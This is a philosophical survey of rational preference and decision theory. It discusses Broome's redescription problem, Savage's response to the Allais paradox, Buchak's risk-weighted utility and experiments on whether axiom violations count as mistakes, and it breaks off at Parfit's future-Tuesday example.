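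Dreier's test uses an imaginary choice between Hr and M. The choice is imaginary because Hr means staying at home when the alternative is Rome, so it can't be offered against mountaineering. If Maurice would prefer Hr to M, he has the extra preference that his defence needs. If he would prefer M, his preferences are circular again, Hr > R > M > Hr. The test can therefore show that his preferences are inconsistent without anyone having to decide whether it is sensible to mind looking like a coward.

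Mamou offers two counterexamples. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. She would rather ski than stay at home even if Rome had been the alternative to home. She therefore fails Dreier's test, although her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's.

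Dreier's test checks the wrong option here, because for Mauricette it is Rome that changes with the alternative. If we distinguish Rome when she could have gone skiing from Rome when she could have stayed at home, her ranking from best to worst is Rome when she could have gone skiing, skiing, home, and Rome when she could have stayed at home. That ranking is not circular. Dreier could extend his test to cover any option that the person says has changed. Mamou foresees a repair of this kind and objects that people would have to compare a great many impossible pairs before they could claim to be rational. Ten holidays, offered two at a time, would produce ninety options distinguished in this way. But a person can have consistent preferences without having checked all of them, much as she can have consistent beliefs without having listed them.

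Alanis, the other counterexample, is like Mauricette except that she also prefers Hr to M, because she values the relief of not being homesick in Rome more than skiing. She passes Dreier's test, but Mamou thinks the test picks out the wrong preference, because her feelings about Rome are what explain her choices. He may be right about the explanation, but his point is weaker as an objection to the consistency view, since Alanis can rank her options Hr > R > M > Hm, and her preferences are then consistent whatever explains them.

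A more practical difficulty is finding out people's preferences about impossible options. Baccelli and Mongin point out that someone may not understand the distinction a theorist wants to draw, or may understand it and not care. A dinner guest can know which slice of cake politeness requires her to take and ignore the requirement. Asking people works well enough for choices about cake, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt it would work for more complicated ones.

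In a 1991 essay, Philip Pettit looks instead at the properties that make people want things. In Mamou's illustration, John would like to go to the cinema tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend time with him. The outing has one property he wants and another he doesn't. The philosopher Lara Buchak draws from Pettit's work the principle that outcomes differ only if they differ in properties that the person wants or wants to avoid. Later theorists built formal models of preference on a similar idea. For Maurice, Hm looks cowardly and Hr doesn't, so they are different outcomes.

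Pettit concludes that decision theory can't stand by itself, because it depends on our everyday ways of explaining what people want. Mamou thinks Pettit doesn't give enough support for this claim. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that the appeal to properties is separate from the appeal to actual preferences, since the properties a person cares about are usually the reasons for her preferences. The two approaches should therefore divide outcomes in the same way. But Pettit's approach makes the question easier to put to Maurice, who can say whether looking like a coward bothers him without imagining an impossible choice.

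### Whether the description comes first

Mamou himself replies that Broome expects the wrong thing of decision theory. Anyone who applies the theory starts from a description of the options and assumes that it includes everything the person choosing cares about. If we describe bets on the colour of a ball from an urn only as sums of money, we assume that the bettor doesn't also care about the colour for its own sake. Maurice can say that either {H, R, M} or {Hr, Hm, R, M} is a complete description of his options, but not both. He is irrational under the first description but not under the second. Mamou thinks that neither decision theory nor moderate Humeanism determines which description to use, so a moderate Humean can accept limits on redescription without contradicting herself.

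He illustrates this with an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, people choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and most prefer the certainty. In the other, they choose between 400 deaths for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, and most prefer the gamble. The two versions are the same if all that matters is how many people live and die. To call the subjects inconsistent, we have to assume that this is all that matters to *them*, and that they see no difference between being saved and not dying.

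Mamou is right that every charge of inconsistency relies on an assumption like this, but his reply only shifts Broome's problem to the question of which descriptions are admissible. If Maurice may choose any description that makes his preferences consistent, transitivity still places no constraint on them. Mamou wants a separate theory of representation to settle which descriptions are admissible, and he admits that an argument against Humeanism might succeed there. If that theory based the description on what Maurice actually cares about, it would need something like Dreier's test or Pettit's properties. If the description also depended on what he *should* care about, Broome would be right.

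One might hope to avoid choosing a description by using Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of a broad option is an average of the more specific ways it could turn out. Let C be the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward. Then

Des(H) = P(C | H) × Des(H and C) + P(not C | H) × Des(H and not C).

Suppose that he gives Hr a value of 3, Rome 2, mountaineering 1 and Hm 0. Before he learns his options, he thinks staying at home is as likely as not to make him look like a coward, so H is worth 1.5, between Rome and mountaineering. When he learns that the alternative is mountaineering, the value of H drops to 0. The formula links the two descriptions, but Mamou points out that somebody still has to decide that C belongs in the calculation.

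Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, accepts that any behaviour can be made to fit expected utility theory but doesn't think this is a fault. For any behaviour, we can imagine someone whose only goal is to behave that way and who pursues this goal very well. A general theory of how to pursue goals should allow for her. He thinks much of the dispute is verbal. Economists want to predict what people will buy, so they assign utility to material goods, while philosophers want a utility function to include everything a person ultimately cares about.

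Schwarz also objects to Broome's principle of individuation, and to a similar one that Gustafsson uses. If a woman prefers x to y although rationality requires her to be indifferent, and she pays to get x, Broome's principle implies that x and y are the same outcome, so she has paid for nothing and violated expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks that she has done what she should, given what she wants, and that the fault is in her desire. This diagnosis seems better than Broome's. But the objection doesn't affect Broome's other remedy, the requirement of indifference, which also treats x and y as different and on which her mistake is to prefer one. The diagnosis doesn't support the consistency view either, since Schwarz is willing to call a desire irrational.

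### What a preference would have to be

Dreier's reply assumes that Maurice has a preference between Hr and M even though he could never choose between them. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood asks what sort of mental state a preference is. He considers three answers and argues that each one defeats the "neo-Humean" theory that rational people maximise expected utility, where utility measures how strongly they prefer things.

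Likings are often mixed, and that isn't irrational. You can enjoy a friend's company because he is witty and also dislike it because he is heartless. Such likings don't add up to one ranking, which is a problem for the idea that to prefer something is to like it more. Wedgwood thinks that asking which you like more "all things considered" is really asking for a choice or a judgement.

If a preference is a choice, it can depend on what else is available. Wedgwood uses Broome's example of a person choosing between a career in the army and one in the church, neither of which seems better. If those are the only options, she counts both as eligible. If an army career that pays $500 more is added, that career and the church are eligible, but the original army career is not. On Wedgwood's reading, the person now prefers the church to the original army career, although she had no preference between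 them before, and no fixed set of utilities can represent both facts.

A neo-Humean could follow Maurice and say that an army career is a different option when a better-paid one is available. Wedgwood thinks this is fatal if having a utility function just means having preferences that satisfy the axioms. The theorems that turn preferences into utilities require the same outcome to appear in many different gambles. If Cardiff became a different outcome each time the alternatives changed, we would have no fixed points for placing Bangkok on the traveller's utility scale. So even if redescription rescues transitivity, it may prevent us from assigning utilities.

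The army example is less damaging than Wedgwood suggests, because a neo-Humean can insist that preferences concern two options at a time. The person then has no preference between the church and either army career, but prefers the better-paid army career to the original one. A set of utility functions can represent her if they disagree about the church but all rank the better-paid army career above the original. When all three options are available, no function in the set ranks the original first, so it is ineligible. This reply doesn't help with Maurice or the polite guest, whose pairwise preferences are circular. In those cases the neo-Humean has to split outcomes, using features, such as looking like a coward, that could in principle occur in many different gambles.

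The remaining possibility is that a preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another. This judgement has to compare the options' *expected* goodness, calculated in the same way as expected utility, because simply believing that A is better than B isn't enough. Suppose you think it slightly more likely than not that A is better, but A would be only slightly better, whereas B, if better, would be much better. You would be sensible to choose B. Rankings by expected goodness are automatically transitive. But Wedgwood argues that they also make preference and utility redundant, because the person is now guided by her beliefs about what is good.

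He takes this to support a "neo-Aristotelian" theory, in which rational people maximise expected "choiceworthiness". An option's choiceworthiness can vary with the alternatives, so the church can be more choiceworthy than the original army career when the better-paid army career is available, but not otherwise. On such a theory, Maurice's defence would depend on whether the alternative really makes staying at home less worth choosing, and nobody can settle that by relabelling the option.

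Someone could think of preferences as judgements about value and still hold the consistency view, as Bradley does on Thoma's account. A man with bizarre beliefs about what is good can maximise expected goodness as he judges it. To call him irrational, Wedgwood needs the further claim that beliefs about goodness can be irrational even when they are consistent. Many people would accept that claim, but it doesn't follow from the argument about measurement.

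### What is left of Broome's dilemma

Broome is right about choices. The consistency view gives us no grounds to call Maurice irrational until we know what he cares about, because there is always some set of concerns that would make sense of which holiday he took from each pair.

But a moderate Humean who knows that can still disagree with an extreme one. Suppose Maurice admits that he doesn't mind looking like a coward, and that staying at home is the same to him whatever the alternative was. His preferences are then circular under the only description he accepts, and only the moderate Humean can call them irrational. So Broome hasn't shown that the two positions are the same, unless we look only at practical preferences.

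His argument is stronger if Maurice's concern is stranger. Suppose Maurice doesn't care what people think of him, but hates staying at home when the alternative begins with the letter M. He understands that this is only a letter, would pay to avoid the situation, and ranks all four outcomes without circularity. He passes Dreier's test, and Pettit's too, since he really does want to avoid that property. Under either of Broome's remedies he is irrational, because the first letter of "mountaineering" is no reason to prefer anything. A consistency theorist can doubt that he is sincere, or suggest that he would lose the aversion if he thought about where it came from. If he is sincere and still has it, she must accept that he is rational. Broome expects her to find this intolerable, but she may not if she already accepts that a man can rationally prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger.

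## Savage and the Allais gambles: correcting a preference by reasoning

Broome's holidaymaker can keep his strange aversion to the letter M because it is consistent with his other preferences. The American statistician Leonard Savage, by contrast, had ordinary preferences that were inconsistent. In May 1952 he went to a symposium in Paris to present the axioms he later published in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which became the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Over lunch, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between some imaginary gambles, and Savage's choices violated one of his own axioms. After thinking about it, he reversed one of the choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

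Savage's remark is surprising because he wanted his axioms mainly to "police" his own decisions for consistency, and he thought of preferences as subjective. Yet he seems to have found a mistake in one of his preferences by thinking about it, and according to the reasons view, a rational person should be able to do that.

### Two pairs of gambles

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, set out the choices as Savage described them. (The prizes would be about ten times as large in 2020 dollars.) The first choice is between these two:

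- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second choice is between these:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $500,000, and otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and otherwise nothing.

Savage chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, and he expected many of his readers to do the same. In the first pair, the chance of a very large fortune doesn't seem worth even a small risk of missing a large one. In the second pair, the chances of winning are nearly equal, so the gamble with the much bigger prize looks better.

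No utility function fits both choices. Let n be the utility of nothing, h the utility of $500,000 and m the utility of $2,500,000. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have

h > 0.10m + 0.89h + 0.01n, and so 0.11h > 0.10m + 0.01n.

If she also prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

0.10m + 0.90n > 0.11h + 0.89n, and so 0.10m + 0.01n > 0.11h.

The two results contradict each other whatever the numbers are, and ordinary caution about money doesn't remove the contradiction. A person who thinks $2,500,000 hardly better than $500,000 can set m only slightly above h, which explains why she takes Gamble 1 but also makes Gamble 3 better than Gamble 4. She could treat "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" as a different outcome from plain "nothing", but that defence faces the emptiness problem.

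### Savage's second thoughts

Savage then pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which would be drawn.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the draw produces ticket 12 or higher, it makes no difference which gamble Savage chose from either pair. He therefore had to think only about tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 3 is the same as Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 is the same as Gamble 2. Both choices depended on whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found that he would rather keep the gift, and concluded that he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, as before, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

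Savage was relying on what he called the sure-thing principle. He illustrated it with a businessman who is thinking of buying some property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew the Democrat was. So he should buy now, although he doesn't know who will win. The principle also applies if he would prefer to buy if one candidate won and would be indifferent if the other did, as long as he doesn't regard the first outcome as virtually impossible. The Allais gambles are a case of this kind, since Savage had a preference about tickets 1 to 11 and was indifferent about the rest.

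The axiom he had broken, which he called P2, is a more formal relative of the principle. Under P2, if two gambles give the same prize on certain tickets, replacing that prize with another in both gambles must not change which gamble a person prefers. P2 does for numbered tickets roughly what independence does for probabilities.

Savage thought that the step from two choices to one had a claim to "universality, or objectivity", but he settled the remaining choice by consulting his "purely personal taste". A bolder person, who would swap the gift for the ten chances in eleven, could follow the same argument and arrive at Gambles 2 and 4. She would have to give up her preference for Gamble 1, which Savage kept. So far this is compatible with the consistency view. The argument rules out a combination of preferences, and each person's taste determines which combination she should have instead.

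But Savage said that preferring Gamble 4 had itself been an error, not only that the combination was irrational. He admitted that there is an important sense in which preferences "cannot be in error". To explain the "more subtle sense" in which they can, he described a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to have a radio installed, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he certainly wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he realises that he has made a mistake. Here too, the mistake is one particular preference, the wish to buy the radio.

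### Whether anyone can reason with preferences

Broome asks whether people can reason their way to rational preferences. On his account, reasoning is a conscious process in which a person starts from some attitudes and forms a new one by following a rule that seems right to her. She reasons about what the attitudes are about. The traveller choosing a city might think, "Rather Cardiff than Bangkok. Just as well Bangkok as Amsterdam. So, rather Cardiff than Amsterdam." She need not think about the fact that she has these preferences, or about what rationality requires.

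Writers on rationality often state a requirement, such as transitivity, and assume that anyone who accepts it can reason her way to satisfying it. Broome finds several difficulties with this assumption in his 2013 book *Rationality Through Reasoning*. If the academic with circular preferences among contracts comes to believe that her preferences ought to be transitive, that belief doesn't give her a rule for getting from one preference to another, any more than believing that she ought to speak French would give her the grammar.

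She might try to form an intention to have the right preferences, but transitivity doesn't tell her which preference to have. It tells her only which ones can't go together. To break the circle, she has to *lose* a preference, and in Broome's theory reasoning can create attitudes but can't remove them. Nor can she usually acquire a preference just by intending to. Broome is inclined to think that a preference is a belief that one thing is better than another, and people can't believe things at will. She could hire a hypnotist, but that would not be reasoning. (He allows that it might be possible if a preference is merely a state that would lead her to choose one option over another, since some states of that kind are intentions.)

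Dietrich and colleagues think that Savage avoids these difficulties, because he doesn't start from any belief about rationality. They reconstruct his thinking about the second pair like this:

1. Assuming that the ticket is between 1 and 11, rather Gamble 3 than Gamble 4.
2. Assuming that it is between 12 and 100, just as well Gamble 3 as Gamble 4.
3. Maybe it is between 1 and 11.
4. So, rather Gamble 3 than Gamble 4.

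Every line of Savage's reasoning is about the gambles. He infers the fourth line from the first three by a rule that seemed right to him, as it does to many of his readers. He could follow that rule without first believing that rationality required him to.

At this point, though, Savage has two contradictory preferences, the new one for Gamble 3 and the old one for Gamble 4. On the reconstruction by Dietrich and colleagues, the old preference then fades through an automatic process that he merely notices, not through a step of reasoning. Savage described something similar when he wrote that if he looked at three circular preferences side by side, he would find that at least one was "not a preference at all", or no longer one.

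It is harder to explain why he gave up that preference and kept the new one. His reasoning alone can't show that the new one was better, because one of his premises was the unreasoned feeling that he would rather keep the gift. He also admitted that Gamble 4 still attracted him. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that he sided with the preference for Gamble 3 because he approved of the numbered-ticket description that produced it.

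A defender of the reasons view will say that Savage was right to approve of the lottery description, because it shows which draws his choice can affect and the original description doesn't. That reason is plausible, but Savage can't easily give it. In his theory, the value of a gamble depends only on its prizes and their probabilities, and Allais had stated all of those plainly. Savage also had to assume that it doesn't matter how the prizes of the two gambles line up on particular tickets, since otherwise he couldn't treat the lottery as a version of Allais's question. So he can't say that the tickets gave him new information about the gambles. They helped him notice how his choice between the gambles was related to a simpler choice, and somebody who doubts the sure-thing principle can notice the same thing without changing their preferences.

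### Why outsiders can't do it for him

Many economists would like to help people correct such errors. In their book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that people often make choices they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They think policies should steer people towards the choices they would have made under those conditions, so that they are better off "as judged by themselves". To design such a policy, an economist has to work out what a person would prefer without the errors. Much of the evidence that people make these errors comes from violations of the axioms.

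Dietrich and colleagues find no such error in Savage's answers at lunch. He understood the prizes and the probabilities. He didn't give in to a temptation against his better judgement, and he made no slip in reasoning, because he answered without reasoning. He hadn't thought of the comparison involving tickets 1 to 11, but that means only that he had not yet gone through his later argument. It doesn't identify anything that distorted his preference for Gamble 4. An economist who removed every recognised source of error from his answers would still have left them inconsistent.

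The radio example raises the same problem. The man compares $2,228.41 with $2,134.56 at one moment and $93.85 with nothing at another, and the same sum feels smaller in the first comparison. Savage assumes that the first comparison makes him too casual about money. Other economists, trying to explain why people are so cautious about very small bets, have assumed that the second kind of comparison misleads people. We can't tell from the man's inconsistency which view is right.

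An adviser could still take someone through Savage's argument and see whether she changed her mind. Dietrich and colleagues accept this, because she would then be judged by her own standard. But she might agree with every step, notice that she now has contradictory preferences, and lose the new one for Gamble 3 rather than the old one for Gamble 4. Or she might give up her preference for Gamble 4, but regain it as soon as she returned to Allais's wording.

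This limits what an adviser can infer from an inconsistency, and it supports the worry about paternalism that makes the consistency view attractive. It does not show that outsiders can never recognise a mistaken preference. Someone who thought there were good independent reasons to take Gamble 3 could believe that Savage's first answer was wrong even if Savage never agreed.

### Buchak's defence of the Allais choices

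Allais thought his choices were reasonable, and Lara Buchak gives the most developed philosophical defence of his side in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She accepts that rational people choose means to their ends and should take account of how much they value each outcome and how likely it is. But she thinks they also have to decide how to balance making sure of something good against the chance of something better. Expected utility theory leaves no room for that decision, because it requires everyone to weight each possible gain by exactly its probability.

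In Buchak's theory, we start with the utility of a gamble's worst outcome and then add each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives small probabilities very little weight. Suppose that she assigns nothing a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2,500,000 a utility of 2. Then the four gambles have these values:

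- Gamble 1: 1
- Gamble 2: r(0.99) × 1 + r(0.10) × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
- Gamble 3: r(0.11) × 1 = 0.0121
- Gamble 4: r(0.10) × 2 = 0.02

She prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, just as Savage did at lunch. For her, raising the chance of a fortune from 99% to 100% is worth about ten times as much as raising it from 10% to 11%. She can explain why tickets 12 to 100 matter, even though they pay the same in both gambles of a pair. In the first pair, they leave ticket 1 as the only ticket that can keep her from a guaranteed fortune, whereas neither gamble in the second pair guarantees one.

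A common reply is that her preferences will lead her to lose money when she learns about the draw in stages. Suppose she holds Gamble 2 and pays a dollar to exchange it for Gamble 1. Before the draw is announced, a dealer tells her whether the winning ticket is in the range 1 to 11. If it isn't, she gets $500,000, as she would have with Gamble 2. If it is, the dealer offers her ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000 in place of her certain $500,000. She values the offer at r(10/11) × 2, or about 1.65, and the certain sum at 1, so she accepts. Whichever ticket wins, she has paid a dollar to end up with what Gamble 2 would have given her.

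If she sees this coming, she won't pay for the exchange. But suppose she already has Gamble 1. She knows that if the dealer tells her the range and makes his offer, she will accept it and in effect have Gamble 2, which now seems worse to her. So she would pay him to keep quiet. Buchak accepts that it can sometimes be rational for a cautious person to refuse free information, which many of her critics find hard to believe. Buchak's defender can also say that the person should resolve at the start to keep the $500,000 and then stick to that plan, but this leads back to the dispute over resolute choice.

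The example also shows how little a person's Allais choices tell us about which one is mistaken. This woman would take the ten chances in eleven, so if Savage converted her to the sure-thing principle, she would keep Gamble 4 and give up Gamble 1. Savage began with the same two choices, but the same argument led him to give up Gamble 4 instead.

Buchak's theory is about how people may rationally choose, and few people seem to follow it exactly. It drops independence but keeps transitivity, completeness and the rule that a gamble with better chances is better. In *Ever Since Allais* (2025), Dembo, Kariv and colleagues tested all the axioms of expected utility theory together, analysing each person's choices separately. For the vast majority of their subjects, departures from independence were small compared with departures from the axioms Buchak keeps. Someone whose choices are that inconsistent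 may have taken Gamble 4 without having a settled attitude to risk.

### Arguing with people about their choices

The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a test of whether a violation is a mistake. In his view, behavior is rational for someone if she doesn't want to change it after a theorist has explained to her what she is doing. This procedural view makes the question partly experimental.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had already tried something like this in 1974. As Dietrich and colleagues describe it, 29 people made the two Allais choices, for imaginary money, and 59% of them chose as Savage first had. Those people then read an argument for the sure-thing principle by a fictional Dr S. The others, whose choices fitted the principle, read an argument for the Allais choices by a fictional Dr A. When allowed to choose again, most people in both groups kept their original answers, and Dr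 A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S.

With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance. Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment in 2024 with 147 people, whom they paid according to their choices. At first, 60 of them violated the sure-thing principle. After reading the argument for it, 32 of the 60 changed their choices to follow it. But 33 of the 87 who had followed the principle now violated it, 31 of them by making the choices that Allais defended. Overall, about 41% of participants violated the principle both before and after.

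The two arguments did change the kind of violation people made. Before reading them, the violators were fairly evenly divided between the Allais pattern and its reverse, which combines the riskier gamble from the first pair with the safer one from the second. Afterwards, 50 people followed the Allais pattern and only 11 the reverse. Humphrey and Kruse know of no argument in favour of the reverse pattern. People may have given up violations they could see no reason for, and kept or adopted those they could see a reason for. But nobody had offered them an argument for the reverse pattern, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a clever one would have persuaded them just as well.

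Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked 596 students about investing for retirement, putting what was in effect the same decision to each student in several forms. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) explain in *When Choices Are Mistakes* that the students then saw where their answers conflicted, but did not read a statement of the axiom that connected them. On average, the students revised their answers in the direction that independence requires. They were under less pressure to follow a particular principle, because no authority told them which one to follow. But a student who learns that two of her answers conflict may still think she is expected to resolve the conflict.

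### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to judge people's choices by their own principles. They first asked 110 people, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University, whether they would like various rules to make choices for them. Pictures showed the rules, with coloured circles standing for gambles. For example, a picture could show that if someone chose blue over orange and orange over green, the rule would choose blue over green for them. A subject who accepted a rule might later receive the gamble it picked, while one who declined would make that choice herself.

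Six of the rules were axioms. Besides transitivity and independence, there were these four:

- Dominance: choose the gamble that gives a better chance of winning at least any given amount.
- Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose a gamble from a set of three, choose it from any two that include it.
- Branch independence: if two gambles share a possible prize, changing that prize in both must not change your choice. This is the closest to Savage's axiom.
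- Repetition: make the same choice when you meet the same pair again. (Economists call this "consistency", in a narrower sense than the one used here.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck also paired each of the six axioms with a "control axiom" that reversed its conclusion. Under the control for transitivity, someone who preferred A to B and B to C would choose C over A. If participants were accepting rules out of politeness or to save effort, they should have accepted these too. On average, participants accepted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 11%.

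Subjects then made 33 choices that the experimenters had picked to tempt them into breaking the axioms. People who had accepted an axiom broke it in 30% of cases, and people who had declined it broke it in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the last stage, subjects saw each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and the gambles they had chosen. They could change their choices, reject the axiom, do both, or do neither.

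Subjects had 468 such conflicts with the real axioms. They changed their gambles to fit the axiom in 47%, rejected the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. In the 124 conflicts with reversed axioms, they changed their gambles in only 20% and rejected the rule in 35%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, though they caution against generalising.

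Pooling the six axioms hides differences between them. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one axiom at a time, accounting for the fact that many of the conflicts came from the same people. They confirmed that people accept the axioms more readily than their opposites and that accepting an axiom doesn't help people follow it. But they found clear evidence for only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, that subjects corrected violations of the axiom more often than violations of its opposite.

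They then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Among those who had accepted and broken the axiom, the average person corrected 21% of her violations, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. The effect was still there, but much smaller than in Ohio. More worryingly, 51% of the participants accepted the reversed rule at the start, while 78% accepted the axiom. Many must have accepted both, which suggests that they had not understood what they were agreeing to.

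### Breaking an axiom on purpose

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the Ohio design favoured the axioms, because absurd rules make the sensible ones beside them look better and people saw only lists of prizes and chances, with no hint of why they might want to break a rule. They also objected that people who had declined an axiom at the start were never able to say that they were breaking it deliberately.

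In their own experiment, at the University of Bonn, they left out the absurd rules and called the axioms "choice assistants". The 237 people in the main part could see what each gamble would pay on every draw, as in this example:

| | Numbers 1–18 | Numbers 19–38 | Numbers 39–80 | Numbers 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30. The first also gives a 42% chance of €9, and the second only a 38% chance, so dominance requires choosing the first. But someone who chooses the first and sees a number above 80 will get nothing and know she could have had €30. If she wants to avoid that regret, she has a reason she can state for choosing the second.

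At the end, participants reviewed all their choices, including those that had broken no axiom. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person finally accepted the axiom and changed her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she finally rejected the axiom and kept breaking it. About a quarter of the cases fell into one of these two groups, and roughly 70% of those were intentional. Most of the other cases involved no violation. The intentional share was 91% for branch independence, about three-quarters for transitivity, and 45% for dominance.

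The table compares these results with those from Ohio. The Bonn figures show intentional violations as a share of the violations that the researchers could classify as intentional or mistaken. "Repetition" means something slightly different in Bonn, where the two gambles had the same prizes and chances but paid out on different numbers.

| Axiom | Ohio: conflicts in which people changed their gambles to fit | Ohio reanalysis: corrected more often than the reversed rule? | Bonn: intentional share |
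|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% | Yes | Not tested |
| Transitivity | 66% | Yes | 73% |
| Repetition | 79% | No clear difference | 75% |
| Branch independence | 55% | No clear difference | 91% |
| Independence | 34% | No clear difference | Not tested |
| Dominance | 29% | No clear difference | 45% |

Some of the entries rest on little evidence. Ohio had only 22 conflicts with branch independence, and hardly anyone there accepted the reverse of repetition, so there was almost nothing to compare the 79% for repetition with. Dominance looks weak in Ohio, although 90% of the subjects there accepted it, more than accepted any other axiom, and people in Bonn were less likely to break it on purpose than any other. The safest conclusion is that people who break the sure-thing principle, or its relatives, are less ready to call their choices a mistake than people whose choices from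 three options are inconsistent with their choices from two.

The evidence on transitivity is harder to interpret. The Bonn researchers had chosen gambles for which a wish to avoid regret could lead to circular choices, whereas Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the three Ohio tests one gamble was clearly the best. Nielsen and Rehbeck also counted only people who had accepted the axiom at the start. If we do the same for Bonn, the intentional share falls from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 91% to 63% for branch independence.

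"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of the others. A person can think transitivity is a good rule and still prefer to make her own choices, especially if she expects to follow the rule anyway. If she declined the assistant, broke the rule without quite seeing how, and then clicked through the review without changing anything, Herweg and colleagues would count the violation as intentional. Tiredness doesn't explain everything, since people changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of the cases classified as intentional, but in the other 71% they had turned it down from the start.

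### What a change of mind shows

Someone who changes her choices to fit an axiom may have seen that the axiom is right, but she may also just dislike being inconsistent, or want to do what the experimenter seems to expect. Nielsen and Rehbeck's reversed rules help separate these explanations, because somebody who understands an absurd rule can't have seen that it is right. In Ohio, people still changed their gambles to fit a reversed rule in a fifth of the conflicts. So some of the changes in favour of the real axioms probably have nothing to do with the axioms' merits.

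The merit of independence may explain very little of why people change their choices to fit it. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version of their experiment online with 500 people, focusing only on independence and its opposite. Three-quarters of the subjects accepted independence at the start and only a quarter accepted its opposite, so they did find independence more attractive as a general principle. But when their gambles conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the gambles to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was independence or its absurd opposite.

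The same experiment included a test of cognitive reflection, made up of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Below-average scorers were about twice as likely to change their gambles to fit independence as to reject the axiom (36% against 17%), while above-average scorers did each about equally often. People who changed their gambles also made their first click sooner than those who rejected the axiom (28 seconds against 41). Nielsen and Rehbeck note that a quick answer can be a sign of a strong preference. It could equally be a sign of deference. Neither the scores nor the times suggest that people who think harder come to agree with Savage.

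In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, 53% of those who read Dr S's case for the sure-thing principle changed their choices to fit it, and 36% of those who read Dr A's opposing case adopted the Allais choices. If people were simply following advice, Dr S and Dr A should have persuaded them equally often. The difference suggests that the content of the arguments mattered, though some people in each group may still have been deferring to an expert.

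People who keep Gamble 4 after hearing Savage's argument have not necessarily rejected the argument. Bayle and colleagues suggest that persistent violations of independence reflect a rejection of the axiom, but also that people may fail to recognise a violation because the axiom is complicated. These explanations have opposite implications for whether the axiom is a requirement of rationality under Gilboa's test. By that test, a person who understands the ticket table and still wants Gamble 4 is rational, but the test hasn't been properly applied to someone who got lost halfway through, even if she gives the same answers.

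Dietrich and colleagues doubt that Savage would have accepted the test in any case. He thought he owed his readers an honest report of which preferences he endorsed on reflection, but he didn't think readers' disagreement could refute a principle with a claim to objectivity. His position is therefore less modest than the consistency view usually sounds. If the sure-thing principle binds only people who accept it after reflection, Buchak's cautious gambler is rational to ignore it. If it binds her anyway, Savage is asking her to respond to a consideration that counts against her preferences whether or not she cares about it. A defender of the reasons view can then ask why ends should be exempt from such considerations.

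## The man who does not care about future Tuesdays: consistent but strange preferences

Parfit thought that ends can be irrational too, and in 1984 he imagined a man to show this. The man wants pleasure and wants to avoid pain, and he cares equally about every part of his future, except that he doesn't care at all about pleasure or pain on future Tuesdays. Once a Tuesday arrives, he cares about what is happening to him that day as much as anyone would. Philosophers call his attitude future Tuesday indifference.

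Suppose a surgeon offers the man an agonising operation next Tuesday or a mildly painful one next Wednesday, and he chooses Tuesday. Parfit stipulates that no false belief explains this choice. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. He doesn't think of the agony as a penance or expect it to toughen him.

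### Why his preferences count as consistent

We can write down a utility function for him by scoring each day's pain from 0 (none) to 100 (agony). On Sunday, the utility of a possible future is minus the total pain in it, leaving out future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, that day's pain counts as well.

| Operation | Utility on Sunday | Utility on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Agony on Tuesday | 0 | −100 |
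| Mild pain on Wednesday | −1 | −1 |

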